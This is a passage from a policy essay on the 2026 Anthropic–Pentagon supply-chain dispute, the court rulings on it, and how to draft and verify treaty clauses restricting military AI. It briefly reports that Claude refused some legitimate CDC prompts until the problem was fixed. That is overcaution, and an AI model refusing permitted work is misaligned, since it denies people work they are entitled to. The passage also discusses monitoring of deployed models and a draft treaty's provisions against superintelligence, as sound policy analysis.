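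Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. The two sides were still negotiating during this period. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified the designation, wrote to Amodei about a new contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

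### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August, Lin ruled on the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that this means covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had not properly considered milder measures, although the law requires it to. Michael provided the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, even though regulations assigned that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

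Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. Lin set the designation aside but did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, so even this favourable ruling did not preserve the company's limits on military use.

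The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), defines risk more broadly. It covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. On 25 September, in case No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

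Anthropic argued that the law targeted hostile states and other bad actors. The majority replied that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also treated any lack of advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had since been able to respond and Hegseth had refused to reconsider.

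On free speech, the majority disagreed with Lin about why the government had acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which rests mainly on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Pentagon had responded with a contract. The Pentagon acted against the company only after Amodei rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Lin had noticed that, over the same months, the threat of designation came only once the dispute was public.

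Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law and did not reach the free-speech claim. She thought that "manipulate", in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", must refer to subversive and deceptive acts. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes her objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority treats a contractor as a certain risk merely because it is willing and able to enforce its restrictions. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose. Henderson's reading fits the neighbouring words better. The majority's best textual point is that the 2018 law applies to "any person", whereas the older law refers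 to "an adversary".

Both judgments can stand because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition, but its own ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

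### Whether a supplier should restrict lawful operations

The Pentagon's practical argument is that an armed force has to know its tools will work during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, an officer under attack might have had to wait for the company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but having to call the company for exceptions would be reason enough to worry.

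There is also a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Katsas wrote that it is for the President and the Secretary of War to decide "how best to balance the competing risks", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful military uses. Thayer had supported the government in court, but his objection applies to any such supplier. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier refused to let its model help defend an ally.

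Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing military operations. On this view, Anthropic was like an engineer who says a bridge can't carry tanks, without claiming a veto over the army's route. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account of the February meeting that the government did not dispute.

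Amodei gave different reasons for the limit on surveillance. He thought AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models would weaken the first objection to autonomous weapons but make surveillance more powerful. The surveillance limit is also partly a judgment that the law is inadequate, which is harder for a government to accept from a supplier.

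A treaty would avoid the democratic objection, because the state would have accepted the limit itself, but the practical objection would remain. Officers would still need to know before an operation began what they could use the model for.

### What "all lawful uses" leaves to national law

If a contract permits all lawful uses, it prohibits only what the law prohibits. In a Pentagon contract, the law mostly means American law as the government's own lawyers interpret it.

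American law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is the department's own policy. A supplier that accepted the "all lawful uses" term because it trusted the directive would be relying on a policy its customer could change.

Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance could rule out some lawful activity. Data brokers sell agencies some information about Americans that the agencies might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Each purchase may be lawful, and so may the software that combines the data, but the result could still be what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance. A company and a government could therefore agree that an "all lawful uses" term does not permit breaking the law and still leave most of their dispute unresolved.

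International law makes the meaning of "lawful" even less certain. The US government said the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 was lawful, but many other governments and lawyers thought it violated the UN Charter. Under a contract between an American company and the Pentagon, those critics have no say in what counts as lawful.

A treaty clause that allowed any "lawful" military use would have much the same weakness, since each state would decide for itself what was lawful unless the treaty gave that decision to someone else. A clause that listed forbidden uses would at least stay the same when national law changed.

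### How other suppliers took the work

Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. Hegseth had warned Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the other model-makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

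By June, Michael said, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. He added that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. Michael had reason to make the change sound easy. Still, Anthropic's refusal seems to have forced the Pentagon to give up a preferred product and spend some months replacing it, without preventing either of the disputed uses. Similarly, when Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Project Maven contract, the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies.

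Replacing Anthropic was somewhat difficult. Hegseth considered compelling the company to supply Claude, which he would not have done if another model had been good enough. After the designation, officials kept discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model with the company, and the NSA and NASA were beginning to use it, according to news reports in the court record. A developer whose model is clearly the best can probably win some concessions, but only until a competitor catches up.

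Refusing was expensive for Anthropic. The company told the court that the government's measures, if fully enforced, could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent. It expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked what the designation meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, work unrelated to warfare. These are Anthropic's own figures, but the government did not rebut them.

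If every leading developer kept the same two limits, the Pentagon could not avoid them by switching to another. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, but their employers have strong reasons not to commit to the same limits. The first company to drop them would get the contracts, and competitors who agreed on terms together could face antitrust claims. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated.

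A treaty would stop a government from getting around one company's limits by switching to another supplier, but a government that gave up a use of AI would then worry about rival states that had not.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

On its ordinary commercial service, Anthropic can detect some harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker safeguard, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't alter the model or shut it down once it is on the Pentagon's systems. The federal court for the Northern District of California therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could forbid the use of Claude Gov for autonomous warfare but would probably not know if the Pentagon used it that way.

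Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and the Pentagon also had difficulty checking the model. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, then warned instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. According to Huamani, the department's lawyers argued that AI models are too "opaque" to evaluate like hardware. Anthropic replied that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before use, and Lin found no evidence that this testing was inadequate. The D.C. Circuit was less reassured, because the Pentagon would eventually need new versions and Anthropic would have shaped their behaviour.

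Anthropic could ask how the military used Claude. According to Michael, one of the company's executives questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny notes that press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael nevertheless cited the question in his memorandum as evidence of Anthropic's hostility.

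IAEA inspectors have a written right to question people who work with safeguarded material, so their questions are routine. Anthropic had no comparable arrangement, and its enquiry became part of the argument for excluding it. This is probably the most useful warning from the episode for anyone drafting a clause. A limit on classified uses needs an agreed way to ask about them, whatever technical monitoring accompanies it.

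A developer can try to avoid the need for information by training the model to refuse forbidden tasks. This works on a closed network, but the model has to judge each request from what it is shown. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. It is difficult for a model to tell disease control from weapons research. It would be harder still for a model asked to rank targets to establish whether a person will review the list or whether the war is lawful. Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, such restrictions can also help the Pentagon justify excluding a supplier.

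### Licence terms on published weights

A developer that publishes its weights can attach a licence forbidding military use, but it usually has no record of who runs the model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had little prospect of enforcing its licence against the army in a Chinese court, and it could not recall the weights.

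Discovering a breach often depends on luck. In that case, the researchers had published their work. If an army fine-tuned a model in secret, renamed it and ran it on a closed network, the developer would have nothing to examine.

Even in the United States, the law is not much help. A copyright owner can generally sue the federal government for compensation but can't get a court order to stop the infringement. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, since copyright depends on human authorship and a computer calculates the weights during training. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on the licence as a contract, and someone who received the files from a third party may never have agreed to it.

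Developers can drop such terms as easily as they adopt them. DeepSeek's earlier model licence prohibited "military use in any way". In January 2025 the company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that does not restrict what the model is used for. Anyone who wanted to avoid the earlier restriction could use R1 instead.

Licences probably influence companies that have assets to lose and expect to be sued if they break the terms. Scale AI announced Defense Llama on the same day Meta made its exception for national security work, which suggests that permission mattered to contractors. Such a licence is most likely to restrain a law-abiding firm in the developer's own country and least likely to restrain a foreign army. A treaty could place the duty on the state whose army downloads the model, but only if that state had joined, and someone would still have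 to find out which models the army was running.

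## Writing a clause that prohibits something definite

A treaty can bind a state regardless of which supplier its army uses, but only if the text makes clear whether a particular use is allowed. The drafter therefore has to decide what the clause applies to, which acts it prohibits, what it permits, who resolves doubtful cases, and how the wording will keep up with the technology.

### What the clause attaches to

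The clause could prohibit military use of frontier models, but which models count as "frontier" changes over time. If the term means the most capable models at a given time, an army can switch to last year's model, which may still rank targets well. If the treaty instead sets a fixed level of capability, someone has to measure it, and ordinary office software may exceed it within a few years.

A model's weights are more definite, because they are files that an inspector can compare. But a little fine-tuning changes the numbers, so the clause also has to cover weights derived from the originals. It can do little about weights that are already published. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group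 that wants to halt work on superhuman AI. The paper concedes that nobody could feasibly stop people from using published models, and the treaty tries only to prevent large modifications to them.

Chips are harder to copy than files, so compute is a better target for inspection. The MIRI draft would require every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared facility. This rule would work well for limiting how much AI anyone builds, but poorly for limiting its uses.

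A clause on a facility applies to a known place, which gives it some of the Antarctic Treaty's advantage. But a data centre's outputs can be sent elsewhere over a network, and a state can build a second data centre for its army. A clause could instead cover a joint organisation such as CERN, which has a founding convention and other members with a vote, though its rules bind only its own work. A clause on a service, meaning access to a model over a network, suits a supply agreement because the supplier can close the account, but it doesn't constrain a state that runs its own models.

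A more speculative option is to build the clause into the model's behaviour. *Treaty-Following AI* examines whether developers could build AI agents that follow the text of a treaty. Every copy of such an agent would carry the restriction, but an army that held the weights could probably remove it with further training.

The clause's scope should depend on what the parties want to prevent. If they fear machines choosing targets, the clause should cover every AI model, since a small one can do this. If they want a shared laboratory to stay civilian, the clause should name the laboratory.

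### Which acts it bars

Most older clauses limit "use", the act closest to the harm. A clause on use alone would not cover a company that describes a cryptographic weakness to a navy in a memo, and it might not cover a missile running model-written code. The drafter could extend the clause to a model's outputs, but it would then cover any army manual lightly edited with a chatbot.

A ban on development applies years before a war, when there is still time to object. But it is hard to apply to a developer who may foresee a use without intending it. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, avoids this problem by using design as the test. It bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether or not they have other combat functions. That test might work for a model fine-tuned on targeting data, because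 the data would show what the model is for, but it would not work for the general model it was built from.

Transfer is easier to observe because it usually produces a contract or an export licence. A ban on transfers between countries would hardly affect the United States or China, which have their own developers. To constrain them, the clause would also have to cover companies supplying their own country's armed forces.

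The clause also needs to cover assistance. The MIRI draft's ban on certain AI research forbids states to fund, host, supervise or teach the work, among other things. Otherwise, a company in one country might hire an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government could say the forbidden act happened elsewhere. Military use could be split across countries in the same way. Since companies build most frontier models, each state should also promise not to let anyone under its jurisdiction commit the forbidden acts.

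### What it permits

A clause can list what it forbids and allow everything else, or list permitted purposes and forbid everything else. The biological and chemical weapons conventions take the second approach, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, although neither convention uses the term.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It counts "prophylactic" and "protective" purposes, such as making vaccines, as peaceful. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and even then the "types and quantities" must fit those purposes.

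Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and chemical companies now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a factory hold phosgene for plastics but bans an army from holding any to fill shells. If a factory keeps far more than its production could need, the quantity counts against its owner's claim of a civilian purpose. The ban also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, because the convention defines a toxic chemical by its effect on living things. The convention's schedules list particular chemicals only to determine what inspectors check.

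A frontier model removes most of these supports. The type of model does not help distinguish military from peaceful use, because a hospital and an army may use identical models. Quantity does not help either, because one set of weights can serve any number of users. That leaves intention, which is the hardest of the three to prove. The amount of inference that a defence ministry buys might be a weak substitute for quantity, but it would not show whether the queries were for payroll or targeting.

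The list of permitted purposes causes another problem. The chemical convention permits industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical "or other peaceful purposes", along with protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military purposes that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as burning toxic rocket fuel. The drafters could permit this much because they were forbidding only poisoning as a method of warfare. Frontier AI has no single dangerous property comparable to toxicity. Its permitted uses run from tax advice to protein design, and nobody could list them all, so the clause would have to rely on "other peaceful purposes" to cover most of the economy, and "peaceful" would again be undefined.

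The Biological Weapons Convention treats protective work as a peaceful purpose, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention lists protective and military purposes separately from peaceful ones. The chemical text therefore gives some support to reading "peaceful" as "non-military", at least within that treaty.

For a general-purpose model, it makes more sense to list the forbidden functions instead. The criterion "of types that have no justification" could still be useful for specialised versions. For example, a treaty might use it to ban fine-tuned models with no justification outside target selection, because an inspector could assess their training data.

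Whichever method the drafter chooses, an AI clause should probably exempt permitted military uses with the words "without prejudice", so that they don't gain the legal cover of the word "peaceful". A draft treaty on nuclear material by the International Panel on Fissile Materials uses this wording. It bans production for weapons "without prejudice" to civilian production and some military nuclear activities, which leaves those activities outside the ban without calling them peaceful.

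### Who decides a doubtful case

If the clause doesn't specify who decides whether a use is peaceful, each party will decide for itself, as the space station partners do for their own modules. This is quick and protects secrets, but it gives the decision to the government with the most to gain from a lenient answer.

A council of the parties would be less partial. In the MIRI draft, any party can raise a concern about another, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. An Executive Council can then decide whether there was a violation. The council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself or an inspection of a suspected site. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15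 that decided by vote. The permanent members of the UN Security Council held five of the seats but had no veto. That council could have ruled against the United States or China, which also gives them a reason not to join the treaty.

A court such as the International Court of Justice would be more independent still. But a case can take years, and an army is unlikely to show judges its classified prompts. A court seems better suited to deciding what the clause means than what happened on a particular server.

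A technical body could instead answer questions before anyone acts. The MIRI draft gives one of its divisions this task for AI research, so that a laboratory can ask whether a planned project would be prohibited. A manufacturer could similarly ask whether it may use a model on parts for both airliners and fighters. Armies would rarely ask about operations, because asking would reveal their plans. Still, published answers to the less secret questions would gradually make the clause more definite.

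### How the list changes

A list of forbidden functions will become outdated faster than a general principle. If it names "large language models", engineers may soon be using something else. The list would then need updating, but formal treaty amendments are rare. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the Outer Space Treaty or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Treaties usually put the details in an annex that the parties can change more easily than the main articles. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change certain limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Changes to the main articles need the council's consensus, and all parties meet every three years to review how the agreement is working.

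An annex that is easy to change is also easy to weaken, especially if the parties are military allies. One remedy would be to let a majority add a prohibited function but require a unanimous vote to remove one. States might hesitate to join on those terms, since they could later be bound by a ban they had voted against. A right to opt out of new entries would reassure them, but it would leave parties with different duties.

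The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of the problem because its schedules of chemicals can be changed to alter what inspectors look at without altering what the convention bans. An AI treaty could list models or chips for inspection in the same way. It could not do this with a list of prohibited functions, because changing that list would change what the treaty bans.

### Four model texts

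The texts below are illustrations, not proposals by any government.

- Bare promise: "Each Party shall use frontier AI models exclusively for peaceful purposes."
- Military ban: "No Party shall use a frontier AI model for any armed forces or to develop weapons, or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. This article does not apply to medical care, disaster relief or the rescue of people in danger."
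- Function list: "No Party shall use any AI model, or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to use one, for (a) selecting, ranking or recommending people or objects for attack; (b) finding or exploiting flaws in another state's computer networks without that state's consent; or (c) designing a weapon or component listed in Annex A."
- Civilian-facility pledge: "Each Party shall keep the facilities named in Annex B civilian. Neither those facilities nor any model trained there, including copies and derived models, shall serve military requirements."

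The table shows how each text applies to the six military uses of a commercial model. The column for the bare promise uses the non-aggressive reading, which a court would probably adopt. Under the non-military reading, it would look much like the column for the military ban.

| Use | Bare promise | Military ban | Function list | Civilian-facility pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising intercepted messages | Allowed, unless for an unlawful attack | Barred | Allowed, until a summary recommends a target | Barred only for models from named facilities |
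| Planning supply movements | Allowed, unless for an unlawful attack | Barred, except for medical care, relief or rescue | Allowed | Barred only for those models, and probably not for relief |
| Repairing flaws in military networks | Allowed in nearly every case | Barred | Allowed | Barred only for those models |
| Finding flaws in an adversary's network | Allowed while the operator only searches, then disputed | Barred | Barred | Barred only for those models |
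| Ranking targets for human approval | Allowed in lawful self-defence | Barred | Barred | Barred only for those models |
| Designing a weapon component | Allowed | Barred | Barred if the annex lists it | Barred only for those models |

The military ban makes it clearest which uses are prohibited, but it also stops an army from using a frontier model to patch its computers or run its payroll. Its humanitarian exception solves the earthquake problem, but an army can't plan relief flights with software it has never used. It would have to install the model and train its staff in advance, and would then own a working military planning system that it had promised to use only for emergencies. The words "for any armed forces" cover a civilian intelligence agency that summarises intercepts for the general staff, but probably not one that summarises the same intercepts for the president.

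Under the function list, armies could keep most of what the Pentagon openly does with these models in 2026, including office work. They would have to stop using them to rank targets, even in self-defence, where existing law allows it. The list would therefore add an obligation to existing law without using the word "peaceful".

This clause would still leave disputes, though narrower ones than a dispute over what counts as peaceful. A summary that places a battalion at a particular crossroads doesn't recommend an attack, but it may be all an artillery officer needs. The drafter could add "or locating" to item (a), but the item would then cover much ordinary intelligence work. Item (b) is difficult because rival states often use the same commercial software, so an analyst who examines the army's own copy may find a flaw that also exists in the adversary's network. If the item covered only intrusions,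 it would clearly allow both this search and saving the flaw for later. The annex in item (c) could tempt engineers to design components that fall just outside its descriptions.

The result under the civilian-facility pledge is nearly the same in every row because it depends on which model the army uses, so nobody has to decide how close a fuel timetable is to an invasion. How much the pledge constrains an army depends on the alternatives. The army loses a lot if the named facility trains the best model in the world, but almost nothing if a rival company sells an equally good one.

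The pledge covers every copy of a released model, so it would conflict with a duty to publish like CERN's. Derived models raise a similar difficulty, because a company might train its own model on the laboratory's outputs and sell it to an army years later. A drafter could limit the pledge to models deliberately trained on those outputs, excluding models whose training data happens to include a few of them from the web.

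The function list seems the best of the four for a general treaty, because it forbids the most dangerous uses without requiring armies to give up ordinary software. The civilian-facility pledge suits a joint laboratory or a supply agreement, and a treaty could contain both.

### Exceptions for national security

None of the four texts has an exception for national security, and governments are likely to ask for one. Trade law shows how much the wording of such an exception matters. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include war "or other emergency in international relations" and trade that supplies a military establishment.

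The phrase "which it considers" might make the exception self-judging, meaning that a state can invoke it without review. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled on this for the first time in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it had invoked the security exception and that the panel could not examine the matter further. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that the panel could not review the invocation.

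The WTO panel disagreed, but it left states plenty of room. Its reasoning had three steps:

1. Whether there was a war or emergency is an objective question for the panel. An emergency can be armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability in or around a state.
2. A state generally defines its own essential security interests. It must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain.
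3. The state then decides what is necessary, as long as its measures meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for those interests.

Russia won. It had described the emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, saying it couldn't disclose more. The panel accepted this as sufficient because the conflict with Ukraine was public knowledge. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives for the restrictions and questions whether Russia acted in good faith. An exception can therefore leave states wide latitude even when a panel can review its use.

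The law firm Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* reports that most other WTO members, and every panel that has considered the question, have rejected the American view that the exception is wholly self-judging. But in March 2026 the United States proposed that panels should only note that a state has invoked the exception, according to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in 2024 but stressed that affected states could still seek a "rebalancing" of trade benefits without challenging the security claim. An AI treaty could borrow that idea by letting the other parties withhold chips or model access from a state that invoked its security exception.

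Applied to AI, a self-judging exception would cancel most of each text:

- The bare promise would lose what little it adds to the UN Charter. The Charter's own ban on force would still apply, but a state could no longer be held in breach of the AI treaty if it said that its attack protected its security.
- The military ban would lose nearly all its effect, because a government can call almost anything its army does necessary for security.
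- The function list would fail exactly when it mattered, since armies mostly want to rank targets in wartime.
- The civilian-facility pledge would let a government take over the laboratory in a crisis, much as Hegseth considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude.

WTO-style review would help less here than it does in trade. In a trade dispute, a panel can ask whether a state has relabelled an ordinary commercial interest as a security interest, but a state that uses AI for targeting has a military interest from the start. The emergency requirement may not limit states much either. A 2019 blog post on the ruling, *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, calls it a low standard and argues that any of the American military operations then under way abroad would meet it.

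A reviewable exception limited to armed conflict would preserve slightly more of the prohibition. An army couldn't connect a model to its targeting system in peacetime, so it would enter a war without a tested system or trained operators. That might delay the forbidden use by weeks or months, though a long war would outlast the delay.

Drafters also need to watch for exceptions about information. Article XXI separately lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The same wording in an AI treaty could let a state refuse an inspection even if the ban itself had no exception.

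The biological and chemical weapons conventions are stricter. Their bans hold "in any circumstances" and "under any circumstances" respectively, so a party can't suspend them because it is at war. A state that finds this intolerable can withdraw. Withdrawal from the chemical convention requires 90 days' notice and a statement that extraordinary events have jeopardised the country's supreme interests. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice. For an AI clause, an absolute ban with a right to withdraw seems better than a security exception, because a state would have to withdraw openly and lose the treaty's benefits, which it could keep if it invoked an exception.

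### Limiting capability instead of purpose

Some published drafts avoid the word "peaceful" by limiting how capable anyone's AI may become. In the opening article of the MIRI draft, each party promises not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that this article follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also forbids a specific result. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, also relies on a limit that applies to everyone.

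The MIRI draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues chose numerical limits partly because such limits prevent arguments over wording. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

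The caps apply to armed forces as well as companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. The draft allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, but those sites would still have to show that they were not doing forbidden work. The draft also removes the need to prove intention by presuming that any party that exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

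This largely avoids judging the purpose of a training run, but the exceptions still require it. The technical body can authorise larger runs for safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, subject to an American or Chinese veto, so someone has to decide whether a proposed medical model is really medical. The draft doesn't list defence models among these activities, but it doesn't exclude them either. Its ban on research requires a similar judgment, because it exempts work on specific applications unless that work advances general capabilities.

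A numerical cap also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what would originally have taken 9 × 10²⁴. The parties would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ to keep the original limit on capability. The draft restricts research to slow this improvement and allows its technical body to lower the caps.

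Even a perfect cap would do little about the military uses that exist now. Armies could keep running models trained before the treaty and fine-tune them within the limits. All six uses in the table would remain legal. Most military use is inference, but Scher and colleagues chose to control training, partly because it is easier to verify.

Article XII of the draft lets parties sabotage, seize or bomb another state's AI facilities as a last resort against superintelligence, and the parties agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. If the same treaty contained a bare peaceful-purposes promise, a state could argue that using a frontier model to plan the bombing was peaceful. The argument would be weaker if the target state had never joined the treaty, because the treaty would not affect that state's rights under the UN Charter.

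A cap would limit the capability of new models armies could obtain, while a function list would limit how armies used the models they already had. A state worried about both dangers would need both provisions, and enforcing the list would still require someone to find out what armies were doing.

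## Checking whether a party keeps to the clause

Checking a clause on frontier AI requires finding out whether a party has declared all its large computing sites, whether those sites are doing the work it claims, and whether a permitted model is being used for a forbidden purpose. Most verification research addresses the first two questions, because the researchers mainly want to limit how powerful AI becomes. The third matters more for a peaceful-purposes clause, but the available methods reveal little about what a model is used for.

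### Four claims and six kinds of evidence

The most detailed framework comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND. It begins with declarations. Each party reports, confidentially, which large groups of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, and a large-scale use keeps that many busy for several months. A checker then has to establish four things:

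1. The declared work took place as described, so that a given model really came from the stated code and data, and given outputs really came from that model.
2. The declared work complies with the rules. Someone might test the model, for example, or search its training data for prohibited material.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. The party has no large groups of chips that it failed to declare.

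If all four claims are true, the party can't have broken the rules with large-scale computing. But a violator needs only one gap and will look for the widest, so Baker and colleagues treat the overall chance of detection as roughly that of the weakest check. Suppose inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre and a 90 per cent chance of noticing undeclared work at a known one, but only a 10 per cent chance of recognising forbidden work that the party had described as innocent. A careful violator would mislabel the work, and the inspectors would catch it about one time in ten, even with better satellites.

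The framework has six "layers" of evidence. Each could in principle support all four claims by itself, so several together would provide backup.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
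| Analog sensors | Meters outside the chips record power use and similar signals, while trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Available now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Available now |
| National intelligence | States use their own agents, intercepts and cyber operations | Available now |

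The layers of verification that rely on people need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. States will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until engineers make a good deal of progress.

Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their framework could cover. Their example is a restriction on frontier models specialised for military purposes, which a treaty might express as a limit on data, such as the use of weapons data. They add that "small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications". This is a serious limitation for a peaceful-purposes clause, because an army doesn't need thousands of chips for several months to fine-tune a model on photographs of tanks, or to run it for one headquarters, and they don't claim the framework would detect anything that small.

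### Finding undeclared sites

Scher and colleagues point out that satellites can see large data centres and the transmission lines that supply them. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that nobody had secretly converted it into a data centre. Purchase records provide a second check, since even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

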